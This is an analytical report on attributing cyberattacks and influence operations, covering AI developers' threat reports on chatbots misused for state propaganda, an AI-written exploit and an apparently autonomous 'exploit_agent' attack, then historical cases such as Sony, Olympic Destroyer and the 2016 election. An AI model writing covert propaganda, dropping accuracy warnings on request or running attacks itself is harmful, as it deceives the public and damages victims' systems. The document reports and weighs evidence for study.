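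The Russian government owns Sputnik, so linking the two requires no secret intelligence. A Sputnik employee using a chatbot to write for Sputnik isn't covert either. The deception came next, when the users passed stories through chains of outlets so that each seemed to confirm the others. In one case, Claude warned that some claims were unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings.

OpenAI used the same method on a less obvious network, which it describes in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. The users were linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media group. One of them had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar, then posted six of the tweets. This is strong evidence of coordination, although OpenAI couldn't establish how the text reached the accounts.

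The tweets also offer evidence on whether AI made a difference. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The same model wrote both in one batch, so the size of the audience probably had little to do with AI.

### Who gave the orders

Anthropic's three Iranian cases show how much an investigator can learn from what users write. Anthropic tied each operation to a state propaganda institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users planned campaigns, invented personas and listed people to target. During Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one group attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as Brookings and RAND.

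The users also repeatedly mentioned their employers and job titles, and some of their documents carried official branding. Anthropic checked the people's roles against public sources. This evidence makes it plausible that, as Anthropic concluded, these users worked in or for Iranian state institutions. Iran has opponents who might want to fake such evidence, and Anthropic also caught people linked to the exiled opposition group MEK using Claude to impersonate a real activist. A single remark about an employer would be easy to fake, but an impostor would have had to keep up the pretence through long planning sessions and pick officials whose real jobs fitted the story. Outsiders can check the officials' jobs more easily than the conversations.

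The strength of the evidence varies a lot within the September report, and so do Anthropic's conclusions about governments:

| Operation | Anthropic's conclusion about who was behind it |
|---|---|
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | The Russian state directed it |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) |
| Briefings on Chinese dissidents | A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) |
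| Recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security, rather than the agency itself (low confidence) |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency, with no evidence of direction by any government |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person in Bangladesh, with no evidence of state direction or funding |

In the Central African case, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the initial tip and independently confirmed who the people were.

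In the cases at the bottom of the table, Anthropic didn't treat a government's possible benefit as proof that it was responsible. The French agency's sites ran 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government, and some of the Bangladeshi stories suited Indian interests. An accuser could easily have presented either operation as foreign state propaganda.

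A Turkish company built a system for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts and a dashboard that recorded engagement in the millions for one official. Anthropic also warned that it couldn't verify these figures because they came from the operators' own software. A company that sells fake popularity has a reason to inflate them.

### A Chinese official's progress reports

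OpenAI's most revealing case also depends on a user's description of their own work. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign.

The progress report included a hashtag, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and about American tariffs. Both themes were in the original plan. Because the plan came before the posts, the user is unlikely to have been an outsider who had merely noticed the campaign. OpenAI published the hashtag and examples of the posts, so others can repeat the search,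 at least for posts that are still online.

The propaganda described in a developer's threat report may not have come from that developer's model. In this case, the posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the teams had used them.

Other claims in the reports were much harder to check. The user wrote that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that Chinese operatives had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. OpenAI conceded that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims". It could partly check the claim that operatives had spread fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian, because Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were circulating.

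Officials may exaggerate when they report to their superiors, but this one also recorded unflattering results. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI says less about how it identified the user. Part of its evidence is an overlap with Spamouflage, an older propaganda network that Meta had tied to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. One of the user's prompts described a website that attacks dissidents and called it by the same unusual name that appears in the logo of a known Spamouflage site. This supports a connection to the network, but outsiders can't confirm the user's job.

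### How OpenAI grades weaker links

In later reports, OpenAI was fairly explicit about the limits of its evidence. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first group wrote posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI judged that the accounts' operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, partly because of the work reports they had asked ChatGPT to edit.

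The second group criticized American technology policy. Its users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they belonged to. One X account in this group had also posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", since anyone can repost an image.

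OpenAI made a stronger claim about some X accounts that falsely said ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of them had posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its logs and relied on public behavior instead. The accounts had repeatedly interacted with the second group, and accounts from both networks had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded they were likely part of the same network. Other researchers could redo that analysis if they had the account names and X had kept the data.

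OpenAI was both investigator and target here. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it depends on data centers and benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Chinese propaganda. To its credit, it acknowledged that people have sincere concerns about energy prices and placed the campaign in the lowest of six impact categories. A politician who used the report to dismiss opponents of a local data center would go well beyond the report's findings.

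In August, OpenAI was just as cautious about accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert group in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the accounts "very likely" came from Russia but doesn't claim that the Russian government ran them. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, which anyone with a search engine can confirm. ChatGPT hadn't written these articles, and the operators had mainly used it to write social media posts advertising the site. A few real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

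### Google's view from both sides

Google can sometimes see more than the other two companies. It has logs from its Gemini models, and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins inside victims' networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) uses both sources and also makes claims about AI where Google has no logs.

In one case, criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the attack code, although it didn't believe the model was Gemini. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. The made-up score is better evidence of AI use than the tidy style, because a criminal would have little reason to include one in an attack tool.

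But this evidence only helps show that AI wrote the code. Google argued that AI also found the flaw, since it was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting. Human researchers find such mistakes too, so Google's high confidence seems better justified for the claim that AI wrote the code than for the claim that it found the flaw.

Google's May report also covers propagandists from several countries who asked its AI for help with articles and other material. Google had not found any of the results in public. Without a match like the one from Sputnik Africa, the logs show what the users wanted to make but not whether anyone saw it.

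In November, Google announced what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called "exploit_agent" that compared software before and after security updates, identified the flaw each update had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it against systems that hadn't been updated. Stolen data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French websites. Anthropic had claimed a similar first a year earlier, but in that case people approved the break-ins.

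Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but it did not name a group or government. That was sensible, since people speak Russian in many countries and the comments could be a false flag. A politician repeating the headline "Russian-speaking hackers" could easily change it to "Russia".

### Missing cases

Threat reports can't show how common AI misuse is or which countries do the most of it. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Chance also affects which cases a company finds. For example, Anthropic discovered a Kenyan propaganda campaign after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. A country may also appear in more reports simply because investigators are looking harder there.

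States that run their own models may hardly appear in AI developers' threat reports. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic could ban the consultant's account, but it couldn't stop the system or see what the intelligence service did with it.

None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from China, but OpenAI had described Chinese operations in both February and June. Someone who read only Anthropic's report might think that China had little interest in AI propaganda.

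## How were earlier disputed cyber attributions settled?

Some disputes over attribution began years before anyone could blame AI, long enough ago to compare the first accusation with what came out later. The United States eventually charged named people over the attacks on Sony Pictures and the 2018 Winter Olympics. Australian investigators explained the census crash within months. Russia's claim that American spies hacked iPhones with Apple's help remains only partly confirmed.

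### Sony Pictures, 2014

In late November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and stole confidential emails and employees' personal data. They then threatened the studio, its staff and the theaters that showed its films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un.

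On December 19, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. Its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, is about a page long and gives three reasons:

1. The malware that deleted Sony's data shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with malware that the FBI knew North Korean hackers had written.
2. Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with addresses that the FBI associated with North Korea.
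3. The tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and media outlets in March 2013, an attack that the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

The FBI said it had more evidence but was withholding it to protect its sources and methods.

Each reason the FBI gave for its attribution of the Sony hack depended on an earlier attribution. If the FBI was wrong about who wrote the older malware, it could be wrong about who hacked Sony too. Someone else could also have copied the code or taken over the servers.

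The security firm Norse rejected the FBI's conclusion that North Korea had attacked Sony. Its chief executive, Sam Glines, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible, according to press quotes collected by the blog Rogers Park Bench (2014). A colleague told the Daily Beast that disgruntled employees had attacked in stages, perhaps from July, and that North Korea had only praised the attack afterward. An insider would have known Sony's network, but hackers who had spent weeks inside it would have known it too. Glines also cited "forensic and other evidence" that Norse had collected, so he was asking the public for the same kind of trust as the FBI was.

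In January 2015, James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been breaking into North Korean networks since 2010. This helped explain why officials were so confident and so unwilling to give their reasons, but no outsider could see what the NSA had collected.

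In September 2018, American prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who they said worked for a North Korean front company. An FBI agent described how the hackers had used overlapping email accounts, social media accounts and devices to scout Sony and prepare other attacks, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Some of those accounts had links to accounts Park used for ordinary programming work.

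The complaint made it very hard to sustain Norse's theory that a resentful Sony employee was involved, because such an employee had no obvious reason to share accounts with people who were robbing a bank in Bangladesh. Much of the evidence also came from email and social media companies, which had recorded it before anyone accused North Korea. Still, North Korea says Park doesn't exist, and no court has tested the case because he has never appeared in one.

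The complaint came three years and nine months after the FBI's statement. The United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea within two weeks of the statement, when the public had seen little more than the FBI's three reasons.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On February 9, 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. It also stopped the ski lifts at a nearby resort. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

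Within weeks, people had linked the OlympicDestroyer malware to three countries. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts the conflicting claims. The Israeli firm Intezer found links to Chinese hackers. Cisco's Talos research team saw similarities to NotPetya, malware that Western governments blamed on Russia. Microsoft said the malware used a particular known exploit, then retracted the claim. Two anonymous American officials told The Washington Post that Russian military spies were responsible. Other researchers noticed code resembling that of Lazarus, the North Korean group widely blamed for the Sony attack.

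Some analysts declined to attribute the attack. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after it, warned that such a mixture of overlaps might itself be a false flag.

The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs insert a record, known as a Rich header, of which tool versions produced which parts of the program. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files exactly matched one from Lazarus. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found no other file, clean or malicious, with the same header.

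Kaspersky's researchers were suspicious, partly because the attack made little political sense for North Korea when Kim Jong Un's sister was at the opening ceremony. The technique was also odd for Lazarus, which protected its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123" and was stored in the malware's own code.

Kaspersky's researchers therefore compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist in 1998, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. When Kaspersky built a nearly identical program with Visual Studio 2010, the header was completely different. Someone must have copied the Lazarus header into the file.

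Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper with a genuine header, which someone in France had uploaded to VirusTotal a few hours after the attack. Its timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it after the attack began, and Kaspersky thought they had probably forgotten to forge its header in their hurry. Attackers can fake timestamps too, so the timestamp is weaker evidence than the mismatch inside the first file.

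Kaspersky published its comparison and the fingerprints of both files in March 2018, about a month after the attack. Anyone with the samples and an old copy of Visual Studio could repeat the comparison without having to trust Kaspersky, a Russian company.

The forgery discredited the best evidence against North Korea but didn't identify the forger. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had forged its own header so that investigators would think someone was framing it. That seemed unlikely, because the plan would have depended on researchers discovering the forgery. The attackers' choice of hosting services resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but Kaspersky acknowledged that someone might be framing Sofacy too. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quotes Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk as saying that attribution was "getting impossible".

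In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) alleges that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. Britain blamed the same unit when the charges became public. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says the GRU tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain assessed with high confidence that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

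The official attribution to Russia took two years and eight months and is harder for outsiders to check than the forgery. The American announcement lists what each officer allegedly did but doesn't explain how investigators connected him to the code. Britain gave a probability but not the evidence behind it. The two countries' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because American prosecutors thanked British intelligence for its help, so the findings may not have been independent. No trial has taken place, and the U.S. Department of Justice calls the charges "merely accusations".

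If the charges are right, some of the weakest early evidence pointed to the right country. The Washington Post's anonymous officials were correct, although Kaspersky had reasonably complained that nobody could verify anything in such articles. Talos had also noticed a similarity to malware from the same GRU unit, but Kaspersky had discounted it because the code differed and security blogs had already published the commands the two programs shared. In February 2018, readers had no good way to tell these leads from the wrong ones.

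### Operation Triangulation, 2023

On June 1, 2023, Russia's FSB accused American intelligence of hacking several thousand iPhones, including some linked to foreign embassies in Russia. It also claimed that Apple worked closely with the NSA. Rudnitsky (2023) called the statement "scant on details" and noted that the FSB hadn't said which American agency carried out the attacks. Apple denied ever working with any government to put a backdoor in its products, and the NSA declined to comment.

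In The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023), foreign policy expert Oleg Shakirov calls such accusations "quasi-attribution", meaning claims that are fairly specific but lack technical detail. He considers these common from Russian authorities. In the Sony case, American officials did give technical reasons, though brief ones.

Kaspersky provided the missing technical detail the same day, describing an attack on its own staff. It had noticed suspicious traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi and found several dozen infected phones. The attackers sent an iMessage with an attachment that installed spyware without the owner touching anything. The spyware could send out microphone recordings, photos and the phone's location, and the attackers deleted the original message to hide the infection. Kaspersky called the campaign Operation Triangulation.

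Other people could check much of this. Kaspersky wrote a tool that searches a phone's backup for traces of the spyware. Kaspersky also later noted that Apple had fixed four previously unknown flaws that Kaspersky had reported. Apple therefore accepted that the flaws were real, even though the FSB was accusing it of complicity.

It was harder to show that Kaspersky and the FSB were describing the same operation. Kaspersky first said it couldn't tell. An hour later, it pointed to a statement by Russia's computer security agency that the indicators of compromise were the same, and a senior Kaspersky researcher then said the two accounts were related. They probably were, but the evidence for this was partly a statement by another Russian agency.

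Kaspersky also declined to endorse the FSB's main accusation. Its researcher Boris Larin said the attack couldn't be conclusively attributed to any known threat actor, in a statement quoted in BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature*. Kaspersky had reasons to blame Washington, since the United States had barred its products from federal agencies and the accusation would have pleased Moscow. The attackers had used an iPhone hardware feature that Apple had never documented. That might suggest inside knowledge, but it doesn't show that Apple helped them, because skilled hackers can also discover such features by studying a device.

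Better evidence about the tools came in March 2026, when Google and the American security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit for breaking into older iPhones. Coruna used two of the same flaws as Triangulation. Kaspersky at first confirmed only this overlap, according to The Hacker News (2026). The shared flaws are weak evidence that the two are connected, because the details had been public for years and anyone could have written new code to exploit them.

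Kaspersky then obtained the kit through download links that still worked. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) reports that one of the kit's five kernel exploits, which attack the core of the phone's operating system, was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that all five shared code. Kaspersky had said the flaws alone were not enough to link the kit to Triangulation, but it now concluded that Triangulation's original developers had kept expanding the same code.

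iVerify went further than Kaspersky had. Its cofounder Rocky Cole said the kit was very likely developed "by or for the U.S. government", as quoted in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). He later called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". The code contained extensive notes in native-level English, which is suggestive but could come from several countries or from a forger. Cole's opinion carries some weight because an American company has little obvious reason to help the FSB's case.

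Even if Americans built the tools, someone else may have used them. Coruna was found with a customer of a surveillance vendor, then in attacks in Ukraine, and later in financially motivated attacks in China. But the version that Kaspersky examined included checks for products released in late 2023, after Triangulation had been exposed. Coruna's later spread therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the original group had the tools when Kaspersky's phones were infected.

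More than three years after the FSB's accusation, the evidence for its different parts looks like this:

| What the FSB claimed | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Someone hacked iPhones in Russia with unknown malware | Confirmed by Kaspersky's analysis and Apple's fixes |
| The attackers hit thousands of phones, including diplomatic ones | Kaspersky confirmed several dozen among its own staff |
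| American intelligence did it | Unproven, though iVerify thinks related tools probably came from the United States |
| Apple cooperated | No public evidence, and Apple denies it |

A politician who says that Kaspersky "proved the FSB right" is therefore correct about the first row and wrong about the last two.

### Australia's census, 2016

Australia's online census failed on the evening of August 9, 2016. The next morning, the head of the national statistics bureau said on the radio that it was a deliberate attack from overseas. The minister responsible then said it was neither an attack nor a hack. No official formally accused a particular country, but the speculation that Egan and Nie describe had begun.

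The early claim had some basis, because someone had sent the site junk traffic, some of it from abroad. But the traffic's origin was weak evidence of who was behind it, as in Lin's story of the hijacked computer in Arkansas. Staff also saw what looked like data leaving the system and took the site offline as a precaution.

In November, a review by the prime minister's cybersecurity adviser, Alastair MacGibbon, found that the attacks had been small and predictable. The bureau and its contractor, IBM, had prepared badly for them, and a router had failed to restart properly. The apparent theft of census data was a false alarm.

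The investigation took about three and a half months, far less time than the Sony or Olympic cases. Investigators could question the people who ran the system and examine its equipment, and they didn't have to identify the attacker to explain the crash. Their explanation was also believable because it embarrassed the government that had commissioned it, which would have had a better excuse if they had blamed a sophisticated foreign enemy.

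### What changed people's minds

Microsoft, Talos and Kaspersky all revised their views of an attack after examining the evidence more closely. Kaspersky revised its view twice, rejecting the link between Lazarus and Olympic Destroyer and later accepting the link between Triangulation and Coruna. Both times it compared one program with another instead of relying on a government's assurances, and it published details that competitors could check.

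The FBI first linked the Sony attack to North Korea by citing resemblances between the new malware and older North Korean malware. Another resemblance would have done little to persuade skeptics, who needed a different kind of evidence. The Olympic Destroyer malware later showed that they were right to be cautious, because its makers imitated the same North Korean group and used file-erasing code that looked like the group's own. The 2018 complaint was more persuasive because it connected the Sony attack to accounts and to a person. To fake all of that, someone would have had to maintain the accounts for years and use them in other crimes.

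The Sony case also shows why it is usually sensible for skeptics to leave the question open when an accuser publishes little evidence. The FBI's conclusion held up even though the evidence in its first statement was thin. Norse could reasonably say that the FBI hadn't proved its case, but it went well beyond that when it declared North Korea innocent.

Discrediting a clue also took much less time than identifying the attacker. Kaspersky needed about a month to show that the Lazarus header was fake, while the official case against Russia took until 2020. A month of expert analysis may therefore show that the first suspect was framed, but it probably won't reveal who did it.

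### Why most cases will be harder to check

These cases are famous partly because investigators had unusually good evidence. Sony called in the FBI within hours. Files from the Olympic attack appeared on VirusTotal the same day, and a hotel gave Kaspersky access to an infected server. The Triangulation attackers targeted a company that employed many malware analysts.

Most victims share much less. The hotel that helped Kaspersky hadn't uploaded any samples of the malware to VirusTotal, and Kaspersky assumed that many other South Korean victims had also kept theirs private. Most government accusations are also hard to examine because they include little proof.

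Four well-known disputes also can't show how often governments get attribution wrong. People remember contested cases, which may make errors and forgeries look more common than they are. But a false flag that fools everyone is recorded as a correct attribution, so successful forgeries aren't counted.

None of these disputes was about whether the attackers had used AI, and the kind of evidence that settled them may not settle that question. Kaspersky could still examine the Triangulation code in 2026 because copies of the malware had survived. If a language model only helped hackers choose their next step, the proof might exist only in the AI company's logs or the attackers' own records. Both could easily be gone before an investigation as long as the one into the Sony hack was finished, because the company may delete old logs under its normal retention rules and the attackers have good reason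 to wipe their servers.

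## How far can secret evidence be checked?

When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, it published about a page of reasons and kept the rest of its evidence secret. Outsiders can't examine secret evidence, but they can sometimes learn about it from people who have seen it. The best-documented case is the American accusation that Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Senators, congressional staff and CIA reviewers have since examined the secret evidence behind it, and some of them answered to politicians who had attacked the accusation.

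### Why governments keep evidence secret

A government that publishes its evidence may lose the source it came from. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, withheld most of the evidence on the 2016 election for this reason. According to its *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), publishing the evidence would expose sources and methods and make future intelligence harder to collect.

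Suppose Norland's spies have a copy of a Sudland general's order to attack the tax office, and only four people received that order. If Norland's minister reads it aloud, Sudland has four suspects, and one of them may go to prison or worse. A government can also lose technical access by publishing what it collected. The NSA had reportedly broken into North Korean networks years before the Sony hack, and North Korea might have locked it out if the FBI had published evidence that could only have come from there.

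A minister could refuse to show the evidence even if it were only a rumor from one informant, and the public couldn't tell. Secrecy can also make an assessment worse, because fewer experts get to question it. In 2016, CIA director John Brennan tightly restricted access to an important report about Vladimir Putin's intentions. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that most of the officials who had to review the election assessment first learned of the report at their only in-person meeting. More than 200 officials later received the most highly classified version of the assessment, so the review cast doubt on whether such extreme restrictions had been justified.

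### What a confidence level means

Agencies that can't show their evidence often describe its quality with a confidence level instead. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that covers all the American intelligence agencies, treats this as separate from likelihood. Likelihood has a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. The 2016 election assessment defined the three levels roughly like this:

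- High confidence means that the judgment rests on high-quality information from multiple sources.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but without enough corroboration.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

Two analysts might both think there is a 70% chance that Sudland ordered the attack on the tax office. One has low confidence because she relies on a single informant, so a new report could easily move her estimate to 30%. The other has high confidence because he has intercepts, documents and several informants, so one more report would probably change his estimate little.

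A judgment made with high confidence can still be wrong. In 2002, American agencies wrongly judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical and biological weapons programs. An agency with moderate confidence in a judgment may agree with it but think that it needs more support, so moderate confidence doesn't mean that a claim is probably false.

The levels are also less standardized than they sound. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, criticized the directive for never defining them in a 2019 paper that ODNI later released. All the agencies gave the most weight to the quality of their sources. Some also considered how many assumptions they had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. The paper described an apparent "default to 'moderate'" for most assessments. "High confidence" from the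 FBI may therefore not mean quite the same as it does from another agency, and companies such as Anthropic and Google don't have to follow the directive.

Outsiders can't use a confidence level to test a claim, because it reflects only analysts' judgment of evidence that remains hidden. Confidence levels are most useful when agencies disagree, as they did about Putin.

### The accusation against Russia

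During the 2016 campaign, hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and from people close to Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate. The emails appeared on WikiLeaks and on a website called DCLeaks. Someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be an independent Romanian hacker, also released stolen documents.

On October 7, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and ODNI said in a short joint statement that the intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the thefts (DHS and ODNI, 2016). They were more careful about the leaks, which they called "consistent with the methods and motivations of Russian-directed efforts". Other leakers could fit that description. The statement included no technical evidence for either claim.

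In early December, President Obama ordered a full assessment. Three days later, before work on it began, The Washington Post and The New York Times reported that the agencies had already concluded with high confidence that Russia had intervened to help Donald Trump win. An unnamed official told the Post that this was the "consensus view". That was misleading, because the NSA eventually had only moderate confidence in this judgment.

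Anonymous briefings can inform the public early, and the officials who blamed Russia for Olympic Destroyer seem to have been right. But an anonymous official can choose which secrets to share and faces no consequences for exaggerating. The CIA reviewers also worried that the December leaks had anchored the analysts who were about to write the assessment. If so, an anonymous briefing can influence the official finding that later appears to confirm it.

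By mid-December, members of Congress, several presidential electors and the public were asking for more information, as ODNI's *Statement on Requests for Additional Information on Russian Interference in the 2016* (2016) acknowledged. On December 29, when Obama announced sanctions against Russia, DHS and the FBI published a technical report, *Grizzly Steppe*. Fortune (2016) quotes the security writer Jeffrey Carr as saying that the report "adds nothing to the call for evidence" of Russian responsibility.

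Robert M. Lee, a security specialist who had worked in American intelligence, reviewed the report in detail. Eight of its 13 pages contained general security advice. More than 30% of the internet addresses belonged to rented servers, proxies and similar services that many unrelated people use. The report identified about 30 malicious files but linked only two of them to a particular operation. Its list of Russian hacking groups included "Powershell Backdoor", a generic type of tool. The White House had promised newly declassified information about Russian malware, but many of the files had been publicly known since April.

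Lee nevertheless accepted that Russia was responsible, because security firms had published good evidence for years and the government had confirmed it with its own sources. He suspected that government analysts had contributed useful data and that officials had removed most of it during review. The White House had also presented the report as help for network defenders, not as proof of who did it. A thin public report is therefore poor evidence that the secret case is thin, but it gives skeptics no reason to change their minds. Ron Deibert of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab called the report "disappointing and counterproductive", according to Citizen Lab's *Ron Deibert in JustSecurity on Russia’s DNC hack*.

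The agencies published a declassified version of their assessment on January 6, 2017. They said its conclusions were identical to those of the secret version, but it left out much of the evidence. The main text ran to five pages, followed by a seven-page annex about the Russian state broadcaster RT that American analysts had written in 2012. Outsiders could check what RT had broadcast, but this didn't help them determine who had hacked the DNC.

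The assessment made several claims that people have often confused since:

1. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, hacked Democratic targets and released the stolen material through Guccifer 2.0, DCLeaks and WikiLeaks. The agencies had high confidence in its role in the releases.
2. Putin ordered an influence campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Clinton. The agencies had high confidence in this too.
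3. Putin "aspired" to help Trump's chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

The agencies did not assess whether any of this changed the election result, so a politician who says they found that Russia elected Trump is misquoting them. A politician also misrepresents their findings by treating doubts about the third claim as proof that Russia didn't hack anyone.

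### The 2018 indictment

In July 2018, Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, charged 12 GRU officers. The indictment supplied much of the detail about the hacking that the earlier publications lacked, including the officers' names, units and the jobs they allegedly did.

According to the prosecutors, on June 15, 2016, the day Guccifer 2.0 first appeared, someone used a Moscow server run by the GRU's Unit 74455 to search for English phrases such as "worldwide known" and "company's competence". About two hours later, Guccifer 2.0 published a blog post containing those phrases. An independent Romanian, which Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be, would have had no reason to prepare the post on a GRU server.

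Anyone can read the blog post, but the public has to trust the prosecutors about the searches, and the indictment doesn't explain how they knew about them. Outsiders can check a few other details more directly. For example, the indictment describes a payment of 0.026043 bitcoin, which anyone can look for in Bitcoin's public ledger. The ledger shows that someone made the payment, but not that the person was a GRU officer.

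*Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (Mueller, 2019) traced the operation from the first break-in to the release of the documents. The report and the indictment made the first claim much stronger than it had been in October 2016, but they did little to settle the third, because an officer's search history can't show which candidate Putin wanted to win.

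Prosecutors who don't expect a trial can leave out evidence that weakens their case, and precise allegations can look like proof even if nobody has tested them. But precise allegations are also easier to disprove than a vague ministerial statement. If Russia could show that one of the named officers didn't exist, the whole indictment would look doubtful.

### When a defendant does turn up

None of the 12 officers has stood trial, but a defendant in a related case did answer the charges. In February 2018, Mueller's team charged 13 Russians and three companies over a social media campaign. One of the companies, Concord Management and Consulting, sent American lawyers to court, pleaded not guilty and demanded the prosecution's evidence.

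In 2019, prosecutors said that someone had altered some of the material they had given the defense, then posted it online to discredit the investigation. They dropped the case against Concord in March 2020, shortly before the trial. They argued that a trial would risk exposing sensitive information, and that Concord, a Russian company with no presence in the United States, would face no real punishment.

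A trial is still the best available test of secret evidence, but a defendant linked to a hostile state may want the prosecution's documents more than an acquittal. A government can also bring charges for the publicity and then withdraw them when it has to produce its evidence. The dismissal of the charges against Concord therefore doesn't show whether it was guilty.

### Reviewers who saw the secrets

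The Senate Intelligence Committee spent years examining the 2017 assessment. Its fourth volume, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, came out in 2020 and includes a chapter on the dispute over confidence levels. Although Republicans controlled the Senate and Trump had repeatedly attacked the agencies' findings, the committee called the case for Russian interference "coherent and well-constructed". It also found that the agencies had good reasons for their different confidence levels, according to *Rubio Statement on Senate Intel Committee Report Examining the Intelligence Community Assessment*. Lincoln Daily News' *Bipartisan U.S. Senate report backs spy agencies' findings on Russia* reports that the people who prepared the assessment told the committee nobody had pressured them to reach particular conclusions.

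In May 2025, John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered another review. The CIA reviewers called the assessment "defensible" overall and praised its extensive sourcing, which included 173 intelligence reports. But they said the claim that Putin wanted to help Trump had not deserved high confidence, and that the NSA's moderate confidence fit the standards better.

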